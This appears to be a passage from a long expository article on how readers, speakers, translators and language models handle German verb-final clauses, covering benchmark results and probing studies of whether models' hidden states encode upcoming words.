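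They then tracked the eyes of 28 German speakers reading such sentences. Adding a dative normally makes a sentence longer and moves the verb further back, which can itself affect reading speed, so every version contained the same phrases and only their positions changed. One was the dative phrase ("the naughty son of the industrious janitor"), and another was an adjunct, an optional phrase that almost any verb allows ("as additional payback for the multiple wrongdoings"). Each stood either in the same clause as the verb *versteckt* or in an introductory clause. A second experiment, with 28 other readers, put *versteckt* in a relative clause about "the classmate who hid the football". The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that readers spent rereading the verb.

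| Phrases in the verb's own clause | Main clause | Relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 318 | 346 |
| Adjunct only | 300 | 268 |
| Dative only | 256 | 224 |
| Dative and adjunct | 216 | 311 |

In main clauses the dative made the verb easier to read, and the adjunct had no reliable effect. In relative clauses the dative helped only when the adjunct was outside the clause. Levy and Keller attribute this difference to memory. At the verb, a reader has to connect it with every phrase that belongs to it, and in a long relative clause this work can cancel the benefit of expecting it.

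Surprisal predicts the benefit but not its disappearance, so a reader who slows down at a verb may still have predicted it. The balance between expectation and memory also varies between languages. *Locality in German* (Vasishth and Drenhaus, 2011) found in three experiments that a greater distance between a noun and the verb of its relative clause made the verb harder to process. *Strong Expectations Cancel Locality Effects* (Husain, Vasishth and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that in Hindi a strong expectation can remove the difficulty caused by distance. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* (Safavi, Husain and Vasishth, 2016) found little sign of this in Persian, where distance slowed readers even when the verb was predictable.

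### Waiting for a particle

Separable verbs pose a similar problem. In *Der Professor fuhr mit seinem Vortrag trotz regelmäßiger Störungen fort* ("the professor carried with his lecture despite regular interruptions on"), the final *fort* makes *fuhr* mean "continued". With *ab* instead, the professor would have driven off, and with *zusammen* he would have been startled.

Stone, Vasishth and von der Malsburg (2022), in *Does entropy modulate the prediction of German long-distance verb particles?*, tested whether readers settle on one particle in advance. In some of their sentences only one particle made sense, as with the lecture. In others at least two did, as when an accountant *fuhr* a computer either *hoch* ("up") or *herunter* ("down"). Both kinds then continued with a particle that made no sense, such as *mit*. A reader who had settled on *fort* should have more to revise than one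 who was still undecided.

The researchers looked for the difference in electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They measured the N400, a dip in voltage 250 to 500 milliseconds after a word, which is deeper when the word is less expected. They also measured a later rise over the front of the head, which earlier work links to suppressing a mistaken interpretation. In the first experiment, with 50 readers, this later response appeared larger when only one particle had been plausible. In the second, with 100 readers and more sentences, the difference was reversed. The data ruled out large effects but left open whether there were small ones. The researchers estimated that the same design would need thousands of participants for even a 30% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the second experiment.

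A Dutch study by Piai and colleagues, which Stone and colleagues discuss, had a clearer result. Verbs that can take a particle produced a stronger signal of memory load than verbs that never do, but the number of possible particles made no difference. The readers seem to have expected a particle without predicting which one. This resembles the sentence completions after a dative, where only the word's category was nearly certain.

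### Do speakers choose the verb first?

A speaker knows what the sentence will be about but may begin it before choosing all the words. In *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015) tested whether Japanese speakers have chosen the verb by the time they start saying the noun before it.

Their method relies on interference. People take longer to name a picture of an action if a verb with a related meaning is printed on it. If a related verb also delays the start of a whole sentence, the speaker was probably choosing the sentence's verb before saying the first word.

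Twenty-four students described pictures in two words. For a picture of someone petting a cat, the target was *neko-o naderu* ("cat (accusative) pet"), and the related word on the picture was *sasuru* ("rub"). For a howling dog, the target was *inu-ga hoeru* ("dog (nominative) howl"), and the related word was *naku* ("cry"). Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, so a sentence that starts with its object sounds natural. The students also named the actions with a single verb, to check that the related words interfered. The times to start speaking are in milliseconds.

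| What the speaker said | Related verb on picture | Unrelated verb on picture | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone, transitive | 794 | 761 | 33 |
| Verb alone, intransitive | 786 | 760 | 26 |
| Object, then verb | 764 | 736 | 28 |
| Subject, then verb | 766 | 764 | 2 |

A related verb delayed sentences that began with an object almost as much as it delayed the verb alone, but had practically no effect on sentences that began with a subject. It caused no delay when the students named only the nouns, so the nouns themselves were not responsible. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the two kinds of sentence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and p rose to 0.14 under a stricter analysis. However, the spread of the response times differed significantly in the same direction.

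The most direct German test, by Schriefers and colleagues in 1998, found interference only when the verb came first, and some researchers concluded that speakers don't need to choose the verb until they have to say it. Momma and colleagues point out that the verb-final sentences in that test began with the subject, and that their own speakers showed no delay before subjects either. The German result is therefore compatible with speakers choosing the verb after the subject but before the object. That would be early enough to choose the article *dem* in *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), since *sie* is nominative whatever the verb is.

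The experiment does not show why speakers need the verb before they say an object but not before they say a subject. The verb may have to supply the object's case, so that an early form depends on a later word. Speakers may instead plan one phrase at a time, with the object and verb in the same phrase, or the object and verb may form a single unit of meaning.

### Traces of later words in ordinary speech

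Recordings of natural speech also contain signs that upcoming words affect the present one. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, propose a measure of this influence called conditional pointwise mutual information. It compares how probable a word $w$ is given both its past and its future context with how probable it is given the past alone:

$$\log \frac{P(w \mid \text{past}, \text{future})}{P(w \mid \text{past})}$$

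One of their examples is "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail." After "to", hundreds of verbs are possible, but few of them fit "alligators through the mail", so the value for "send" is high. It is lower in "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", because "post office" already makes "send" more likely.

The measure gives the amount of information that the later word would supply about an early form. In the earlier example with four verbs, *dem* had a probability of 0.4 beforehand and 1 once the verb was known to be *hilft*, so the value is $\log_2(1/0.4)$, or about 1.3 bits. The measure is symmetric, so a reader who sees *dem* learns the same amount about *hilft*, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.75, also by a factor of 2.5.

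Upadhye and Futrell found that speakers shorten words that the following context makes predictable, even after allowing for the preceding context. They also studied slips in which a speaker says one word in place of another. Speakers were more likely to say a word by mistake if it was predictable from what they had already said, and less likely if it was predictable from what came next. Upadhye and Futrell think the first effect reflects how readily a word comes to mind, and the second reflects the speaker's goal.

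Such correlations do not show that the speaker had already picked the later words. As Upadhye and Futrell note, the intended message shapes both what a speaker has said and what they will say. A speaker who has the idea of mailing alligators but has not yet worded the rest of the sentence would also favor "send".

### Translating before the verb arrives

A simultaneous translator from German into English may need the verb before hearing it, because the verb comes early in an English sentence but may come last in a German one. The translator can wait and fall behind, or guess and risk being wrong.

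Grissom, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2014), in *Don't Until the Final Verb Wait*, built a translation system that learned when to wait for more words and when to predict the verb. Their example is *Mit dem Zug bin ich nach Ulm gefahren*, word for word "with the train am I to Ulm traveled".

| German received | What the system does | English so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mit dem Zug | waits | |
| Mit dem Zug bin ich | waits | |
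| Mit dem Zug bin ich nach | predicts *gefahren*, starts translating | I traveled by train |
| Mit dem Zug bin ich nach Ulm | adds the destination | I traveled by train to Ulm |
| Mit dem Zug bin ich nach Ulm gefahren | finishes the sentence | I traveled by train to Ulm. |

The early *bin* helps the translator because many other verbs would need *habe*. Together with the mention of a train and the preposition *nach* ("to"), it makes *gefahren* easy to guess.

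The system chose its prediction from the 100 most common final verbs. It scored each one by multiplying the verb's overall frequency by the probability of the words so far in sentences with that verb. When Grissom, Orita and Boyd-Graber tested this method two years later, it mostly guessed common verbs, so the system relied heavily on learning when to ignore the predictions.

The system could not take back a wrong guess. In another example, the German begins *Er wurde* ("it was"), and the system predicts *gestaltet* ("designed"). The full sentence is *Er wurde gestern renoviert* ("it was renovated yesterday"), but the English reads "He was designed yesterday". The "He" is an earlier mistake that also stayed in the output. A language model writing its own text can still follow a premature *dem* with a verb that fits, but a translator cannot make a wrong guess fit this way, because the German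 speaker chooses the verb.

Simultaneous translation systems commonly use a policy called wait-k, which stays a fixed number of words behind the speaker. According to *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026), a short delay forces the system to invent the verb of a German subordinate clause, with "catastrophic quality loss", while a long delay makes it too slow.

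Newer systems vary the delay. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) uses the translation model's attention to decide when to output text. At similar quality, one such policy translated French and Spanish into English with about a second less delay than wait-k. A policy that otherwise beat all its rivals did not beat wait-k on German at medium delays. German's late verbs are a plausible reason, though the comparison does not isolate their effect.

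Chinese poses a related problem because it puts long descriptions before the noun they describe. The system in *Dual-Stream Simultaneous Translation via 2D Grid Attention* (2026) estimates the probability that it should write, and writes only when that probability passes a threshold. In a worked example, low thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4 led to errors in word order and meaning. High thresholds of 0.8 to 0.9 lengthened the wait for the first word by two thirds and produced no better translation than medium ones.

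Large language models can learn the timing as part of writing. *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline* (2025) trains them to produce special markers that switch between reading and writing, and tests them in both directions between German and English. One example goes from English into German:

| English read | German written |
|---|---|
| Anyone with information | Jeder, der Informationen hat, |
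| is asked to call | wird gebeten, |
| the SFPD Tip Line | das Hinweistelefon des SFPD |
| at 415-575-4444. | unter 415-575-4444 anzurufen. |

The model reads "call" in the second step and writes its translation, *anzurufen*, at the very end. The English verb that settles the case is already in its context when it chooses the accusative *das Hinweistelefon* ("the tip line"), so it only needs to recall that verb, without looking ahead.

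In this direction, the missing piece is more often the object. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026), which has language models imitate human interpreters, gives an example in which the model reads "trained" and then "classify" and waits both times because the verb has no object yet. The model may also drop filler words and condense repetitions, which saves time without guessing.

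These evaluations score whole translations for quality and delay, so they do not measure how often a large language model predicts a German final verb correctly.

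## How well do models handle German clauses?

A translation score reflects vocabulary and meaning as well as grammar. To test one rule at a time, researchers introduce a single error into a correct sentence and check which version the model assigns a higher probability. The two versions form a *minimal pair*. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2016 study of English verbs by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg. It is now the standard way to test models' syntax, according to *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026).

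### A worked pair

The clause *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man") and the ungrammatical *dass sie den Mann hilft* differ only in the article. If a model has learned the probabilities of the earlier four-verb example, it gives *dem* a probability of 0.4 and *den* 0.6. After *dem*, *hilft* has a probability of 0.75. After *den* it should be impossible, but a real model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so this example uses 0.001. The other words have the same surprisal in both versions, so they don't affect the comparison.

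| Surprisal in bits | dass sie **dem** Mann hilft | dass sie **den** Mann hilft |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Verb | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 10.7 |

The model passes because the correct sentence has the lower total. But the faulty sentence had the lower total at the article, and only the verb reversed the order. A much worse model that gave *dem* a probability of only 0.01 and *den* 0.99 would also pass, with totals of 7.1 and 10.0 bits.

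When the error is in an early form, comparing whole sentences mainly tests whether the model still has the article available when it reaches the verb. A model can pass this test from memory, without any lookahead. Open requirements don't have this problem, because the two versions can be identical up to the word that has to meet the requirement. Any difference in probability then shows what the model has retained.

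### Open requirements

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models keep track of a clause that is still to come. It used English sentences such as "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office." The word "as" requires a main clause, much as *dass* requires a final verb in German. A model that has learned this should assign a higher probability to the main clause when the sentence begins with "as", and a lower probability to a full stop after "textbook".

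All four models passed the first test, but only two passed the second. One was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads from left to right and carries forward a summary of fixed size, trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The other was trained on only about a million tokens, but in sentences marked with their grammatical structure. Futrell and colleagues conclude that a model needs either a lot of text or explicit syntax. However, quantity alone was not enough, since an LSTM trained on about 800 million tokens failed the second test. In the LSTM that passed, the expectation of a main clause weakened as the researchers put longer and more complex phrases before that clause.

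In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of five languages, including German. They tested subject-verb agreement with pairs of sentences, only one of which was correct. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%.

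| Construction, with the tested verb in bold | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| The author **laughs** | 100 | 100 |
| The senator smiles and **laughs** | 99 | 94 |
| The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** to watch television shows | 96 | 76 |
| The officers that love the skater **smile** | 94 | 60 |
| The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 89 | 63 |
| The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 81 | 55 |
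| The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 74 | 89 |
| Average | 90 | 77 |

German had the highest average of the five languages. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its case-marked articles may help by showing which noun is the subject. Case marking may also explain the one construction in which German did worse than English. English uses word order to show the subject of a relative clause, but in German the difference can be a single letter. *Der Bauer, der die Eltern liebt* is the farmer who loves the parents, and *der Bauer, den die Eltern lieben* is the farmer whom the parents love. To choose between *liebt* and *lieben*, the model has to keep track of whether the pronoun was *der* or *den*.

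Mueller and colleagues also tested multilingual BERT, a *masked* model, which learns to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides of each gap. On German, BERT scored between 93% and 100%, except for 73% on sentences like the one about the officers and the skater. These scores are not comparable with those of the LSTMs, because words after the verb can reveal the answer to BERT.

### Recent scores

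Jumelet and colleagues built the largest current collection of such pairs, with more than 128,000 in 101 languages. They took real sentences from grammatically annotated corpora and changed the form of the verb so that it no longer agreed with its subject. *BLiMPPI* (2026) adds a test of polarity items, words like English "ever" that need a negative or similar context, and reports German results for both tests. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

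| Model | Agreement (2,298 pairs) | Polarity items (428 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish (German only) | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| OLMo, 32 billion | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 99.0% | 98.8% |

Goldfish did as well on agreement as a Llama model more than sixty times its size. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which gives Goldfish's size as 125 million parameters, calls the agreement test fairly simple for this reason. Models have nearly solved German agreement at this level, so the test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Harder tests exist in other languages. The same paper mentions a Japanese collection in which models scored as low as 17% on some constructions with long-range dependencies, where random guessing would score 50%.

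Jumelet and colleagues found that, across all languages, larger models did better. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot lowered scores slightly. Models erred more often when the correct verb form took more tokens than the wrong one. They also did worse when a noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number or gender, but greater distance between subject and verb did not hurt.

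Some of the pairs may involve early forms. In *Im Sommer springt der Frosch ins Wasser* ("in summer the frog jumps into the water"), the singular verb comes before the singular noun it agrees with. Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences so that one measure would work for both word orders. As in the worked pair, a model can therefore give *springen* a higher probability than *springt* and still score the correct sentence higher, if *der Frosch* is sufficiently more probable after *springt*.

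Pronouns are a harder test of memory. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) had models fill the gap in sentences such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("the vet said that ___ does not work on weekends"). The article and the ending *-in* both show that the vet is a woman, so the pronoun is *sie*. The models, which included a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on masculine and feminine nouns. The researchers then put up to five sentences about another person, with a different pronoun, before the gap sentence. Performance dropped sharply, and in most of their errors the models repeated the other person's pronoun. The left-to-right models did worse with each extra sentence. Human annotators filled all 600 of their gaps correctly.

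As with the agreement pairs, the errors come from competing words. Distance cannot be the problem, because the noun that determines the pronoun is only three words before the gap.

### When one of three verbs is missing

German can stack several open requirements inside one another:

*Der Maler, den der Arzt, den die Dame sah, behandelte, lief einen Marathon.*

Word for word, this is "the painter whom the doctor whom the lady saw treated ran a marathon". The lady saw the doctor, the doctor treated the painter, and the painter ran. The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. Each subject needs its own verb, so the sentence is ungrammatical without *behandelte* ("treated"). Yet English readers find the English version easier when that verb is missing. German and Dutch readers have not shown this effect in experiments.

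One explanation is that readers forget the first part of the sentence and so do not notice that a verb is missing. A competing explanation is that English speakers rarely encounter such sentences, whereas German and Dutch speakers are used to clauses that end in a verb. Language models can help distinguish between them because they learn the statistics of a language but have far better access to earlier words than people do.

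In *Two ways into the hall of mirrors*, McCurdy, Christian and colleagues (2025) measured the surprisal of the article after the verbs (*einen* in the example). If a model has tracked how many verbs the sentence needs, *einen* should have higher surprisal when only two verbs come before it. If the surprisal is lower instead, the model shows the illusion.

| Models | Version with the lower surprisal |
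|---|---|
| Dutch, all sizes | complete |
| German, smaller | complete |
| German, larger | missing verb |
| English, smallest (trained on 100 million tokens) | no consistent difference |
| English, medium (such as GPT-2) | complete |
| English, largest (7 to 13 billion parameters) | missing verb |

The Dutch results match human readers and support the explanation from language statistics. The largest English models do too, and they are unlikely to have forgotten the start of a short sentence. The medium-sized English models do not match human readers, nor do the larger German ones, since German readers have never shown the illusion. The German models were first trained on English and may have kept a preference learned from it, but the Dutch models started the same way and show no such effect. The pattern is clearer when McCurdy and colleagues order the models by how much text in the language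 they were trained on. More German or Dutch text went with a stronger preference for the complete sentence, while more English text eventually went with the opposite.

The researchers also simulated forgetting by randomly deleting words from the context and having a model guess the missing ones. One German and one English model both favored the complete sentence at first, then switched to the incomplete one (the illusion) when 60% of the words were deleted. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that English would switch sooner, because German speakers are better at reconstructing nested clauses that end in verbs.

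All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and such sentences are very rare in ordinary writing. Still, the results show that near-perfect agreement scores don't guarantee that a model can handle nested requirements, and that larger models aren't always more reliable.

### Articles before their nouns

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, tested one kind of early form, the German article, with several models trained on 819 million words of German Wikipedia. Some models took whole words as input, while others took single letters without spaces between words and so had to learn where words begin and end.

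One test was the choice between *der*, *die* and *das* in phrases like *der sehr rote Baum* ("the very red tree"). The adjective ending *-e* is the same for all three genders, so the correct article depends only on the noun. Another test contrasted dative *dem sehr roten Baum* with genitive *des sehr roten Baums*. A simple count of word sequences did well when the article stood next to the noun, but no better than guessing once an adjective came between them. The LSTMs did much better. In the case test, where guessing gives 50%, the LSTM that read single letters stayed well above 80% even with three words in between, and the one that read whole words scored higher still.

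These results are impressive for memory, but they cannot be evidence of lookahead. Each phrase stood alone between two full stops, so the model had no context from which to guess the noun. Its starting probabilities for *der*, *die* and *das* were therefore the same whatever noun followed, and only the surprisal of the later words could favour the right article for each noun.

Hahn and Baroni also designed a test that requires only memory. After *mit* ("with"), which takes the dative, the models had to prefer *der sehr roten* to *der sehr rote*. The LSTM that read letters did slightly better than the one that read words, and neither got worse as the number of adverbs grew.

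Drechsel and colleagues asked in a 2026 study whether models choose German articles by rule or by memorized associations between articles and contexts. A model that follows the rule would represent gender and case separately and combine them. The article *der* helps distinguish these possibilities because it is used for both the masculine nominative and the feminine dative and genitive.

The researchers searched for a small change to a model's parameters that makes it write *die* instead of *der* for masculine nouns in the nominative. In training, they penalized any effect on other combinations of gender and case. If the model chose articles by gender and case, feminine nouns in the dative should have kept their *der*. In ModernGBERT, a German masked model with a billion parameters, the change raised the probability of *die* by 10.7 percentage points for masculine nominatives, 7.3 points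 for feminine datives and 3.1 points for feminine genitives, but only 1.3 points in sentences without articles. The change therefore partly affected the word *der* itself, whatever its grammatical role.

The parameters involved provide similar evidence. For each change, the researchers listed the 1,000 parameters it affected most. Among changes that swapped the same two articles, the most similar lists shared an average of 75% to 90% of their entries, depending on the articles. For changes that involved different articles, the figure was 39%. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. However, the shifts in probability were much smaller in most models than in ModernGBERT, typically below one percentage point. The largest model, a Llama with three billion parameters, showed less spillover. The program that labeled the training sentences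 was also wrong about one time in six.

The study did not test lookahead in any of the six models. Four are masked models, which have the noun as input when they fill in the article. The other two, a German GPT-2 and the Llama model, normally read from left to right, but the added component took its information from the three or five tokens after the gap. The study still bears on what a left-to-right model might need to predict. The model might predict that a dative is coming and then use that prediction to produce *dem*. If articles are partly stored as individual words, it might also predict *dem* directly, without representing case separately.

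### Case before the final verb

The closest thing to a test of *dass sie dem Mann hilft* is a study by Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019), in *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*. They built 7,200 sentences from 50 templates such as this one:

*Er wollte uns sagen, dass der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt.*

The clause *dass der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt* ("that the soldier writes the officer a letter") has a nominative, a dative and an accusative before its final verb. German allows the three in any order, though some orders sound odd. To create errors, the researchers used one case twice and left another out, as in *dass der Soldat der Offizier einen Brief schreibt*, which has two nominatives and no dative.

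The test covered three models: the word-level LSTM from Hahn and Baroni's study, a German BERT, and a simple model that uses only word frequencies. German speakers rated the same sentences. The score is the chance that a correct sentence ranks above a faulty one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Error | German speakers | Word frequency only | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubled case | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
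| Two nominatives | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Two accusatives | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Two datives | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The human scores are low because many of the "correct" sentences have strange meanings. The researchers included versions with the roles swapped, so in some the letter writes the officer. On sentences with natural roles and the same case order as the one about the soldier, people averaged 0.99 and the LSTM 0.91.

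Overall, the LSTM did little better than guessing, and word-form frequency explains much of the pattern in its scores. Nominatives are common in German and datives are rare, so a sentence with two nominatives looks probable and one with two datives looks improbable, whether or not it is grammatical. The LSTM scored 0.84 on doubled datives, no better than the model that ignores word order. BERT did much better, but it has access to *schreibt* when it evaluates *dem*.

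Every verb in the test takes the same three cases, so the required cases never depend on which verb appears. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a left-to-right model looks ahead. The model could pass by learning that three noun phrases in a clause need three different cases, and it could often detect the error before reaching the verb.

Webelhuth's newer project, *Do German-trained LLMs track grammatical relationships?*, may come closer. It describes tests of seven models with between 66 million and 8 billion parameters, some masked and some left-to-right. The tests cover subject-verb agreement, dative case, phrases moved from their usual position, nouns that refer to groups, verbs that require a living subject or object, and polarity items. The design independently varies the number of words between two related expressions and how deeply one clause is nested in another. This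 could show whether models follow the structure of a sentence or just react to nearby words. The abstract contains no results and does not specify whether the dative test measures surprisal at the article or at the verb.

There appears to be no published test of whether a left-to-right model correctly chooses the dative or accusative before a final verb, or *haben* or *sein* before a participle. Such a test would have to measure the probability of the early form itself, before the model sees anything that follows. A single pair would not be enough, because one form may rightly be more probable than the other, as *den* is than *dem* in the worked example.

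The test would instead have to compare two contexts. The preceding sentence could use either *helfen* or *unterstützen*, which both describe helping someone, with an object such as *Anna* that shows no case. If the model looks ahead, *dem* should become more probable relative to *den* after a sentence with *helfen* and less probable after one with *unterstützen*. The auxiliary is harder to test this way because *ist* and *hat* are also main verbs. After a sentence about a journey, *sie ist* might become more probable because either *sie ist gefahren* ("she has traveled") or *sie ist müde* ("she is tired") is likely.

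## Do a model's hidden states contain words it has not yet written?

The output cannot show whether a model chose *hilft* before writing *dem*, so researchers have looked for later words in the model's hidden states. They can often recover some information about the next few tokens, and sometimes about a whole answer, but showing that the model uses this information is harder.

### How a probe works

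The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and names a later token. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on ordinary text as follows:

1. They had a model continue 1,200 passages, always with the most probable token, and stored its hidden states.
2. They chose a distance $k$ and paired each hidden state with the token $k$ places further on.
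3. They used 1,000 of the passages to train a separate probe for each layer and distance.
4. On the other 200, they counted how often the right token was among the probe's top five guesses, and compared the result with a baseline that knows only how frequent each token is.

For a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the probe computes

$$P(\text{token } k \text{ places ahead}) = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

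Training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ but does not change the language model. The probe is *linear* because each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{h}$, plus a constant. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), a probe at *sie* with $k = 3$ should predict *hilft*.

Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one could compute the later token itself. If a model always picks its most probable token, the text so far determines everything that follows, so a probe that contained a copy of the model could predict all of it. Its predictions would reveal nothing about what the model had already computed.

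If the software draws tokens at random instead, even an ideal probe cannot always predict the verb. In the earlier example with four verbs, the most probable verb was *sieht*, at 0.4, so no probe at *sie* could be right more than 40% of the time. The model computes the same hidden states every time it runs on the same context, and the only random step is drawing the token. The hidden states at *sie* can therefore make some verbs more probable than others, but they cannot contain *hilft* on one run and *sieht* on the next.

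### Future Lens

Much of this research follows *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York". The model uses the hidden state at "in" to produce "New", and *Future Lens* examined whether that state also contains "York".

They tried two kinds of linear probe. One predicts the later token directly. The other predicts the final hidden state at the later position, which GPT-J's output layer then converts into a token. They also transplanted the hidden state from "in" into GPT-J while it processed an unrelated prompt, to see whether it would write "New York City". The prompt was either an ordinary phrase, such as a request to hear more about something, or ten vectors trained to bring out the hidden information.

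The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method recovered what GPT-J itself predicted, using the best layer.

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, direct | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear probe, through a hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant, ordinary prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

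*Future Lens* reports that a baseline using only which tokens tend to follow one another scored 20.1% on the second token. The linear probes scored less than ten percentage points higher, and the trained prompt scored 28 points higher than the baseline.

The transplant scores hold up at longer distances because the researchers supplied the tokens in between. When the method had to recover "York", "New" was already in the context. The linear probes used only the hidden state, and their scores fell with distance. All the tests used positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier to predict than average text.

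How much a hidden state reveals about later words varies greatly. With the trained prompt, accuracy on the second token was 26% where GPT-J was least confident in its own prediction and 95% where it was most confident. The method did no better on fixed names such as "New York" than on other text, so the information was not limited to such names. Later tokens were easiest to recover from the middle layers, and the next token from the last layer.

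*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies this method to the position just before "a" or "an" and recovers the word that will follow the article.

### How far ahead probes can read

In Ma and Rui's test on ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily as $k$ increased. At eight tokens, it was no better than the frequency baseline at any layer of any of the three models.

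How far ahead tokens can be read from a model's hidden states depends partly on its training. *LightMTP* (2026) trained linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 positions ahead in small models, some of which had been trained to predict several tokens at once. Later tokens were easier to read from these models than from an ordinary next-token model, though the multi-token models often did slightly worse on the next token itself. However, a method from Meta that was the best at two to five tokens ahead did worse than the ordinary model from twelve tokens on.

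Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers a question. Their probe is a small network with a non-linear step, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on the study's twelve kinds of task. They expected the second model to show more foresight because its reasoning was shorter and more regular.

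In that model, the probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. The probe could predict further ahead only on tasks whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as going through a list of digits one by one. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy was much lower on every task.

Xu and colleagues also tried to read the final answer in advance. One task was to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The table shows the average probability the probe assigned to the right answer after the model processed each of the last digits.

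| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The probe could read the answer only once the count was complete. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, it did better than chance from the first few tokens, but these early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early readings as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

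These distances cover some short German clauses but not many others. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft*, the verb comes three words after *sie*, but newspaper sentences often put ten or more words between the subject and the verb. Such a probe also has to predict the exact token at an exact distance. A model could represent *hilft* as the likely verb without representing how many words will come before it, and a probe for the eighth token would then miss it.

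### Measuring shared information

Another weakness of probes is that their scores depend on what the probe can learn as well as on what the hidden state contains. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has 50,400 tokens, so even a linear probe has more than 200 million weights. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid this weakness.

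Their alternative compresses hidden states into codes. One network takes a large set of hidden states and assigns it a single code from a fixed list, and a second network has to restore the hidden states from that code. The training never involves predicting a later token. The researchers then give one code $a$ to the hidden states of the prompt and another code $b$ to the final hidden state at a later token. They count how often each pair occurs, and calculate the mutual information:

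$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose there are two prompt codes and two later codes, all equally common. If each prompt code always comes with the same later code, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it does so three times out of four, the value is 0.19 bits, and if the codes are unrelated, it is zero. Because the values depend on how the codes were made, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest in the same experiment and interpret only the comparisons.

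They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li used. The prompt's hidden states shared the most information with the first new token, and about a fifth as much with the token ten places later.

In the second task, the models received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from start to goal. The first step is a little like an early form, because it is right only if the later steps can reach the goal. In paths with two intermediate points, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second point than with the first, so the information did not fade in the same way as in the first task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the puzzle by working backward from the goal.

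Each puzzle had two correct paths and one incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. For puzzles a model solved, the test was whether the prompt's hidden states also contained information about the correct path the model did *not* write. The next-token model's hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with that path as with the decoy. With longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model solved 60% of the puzzles instead of 92%.

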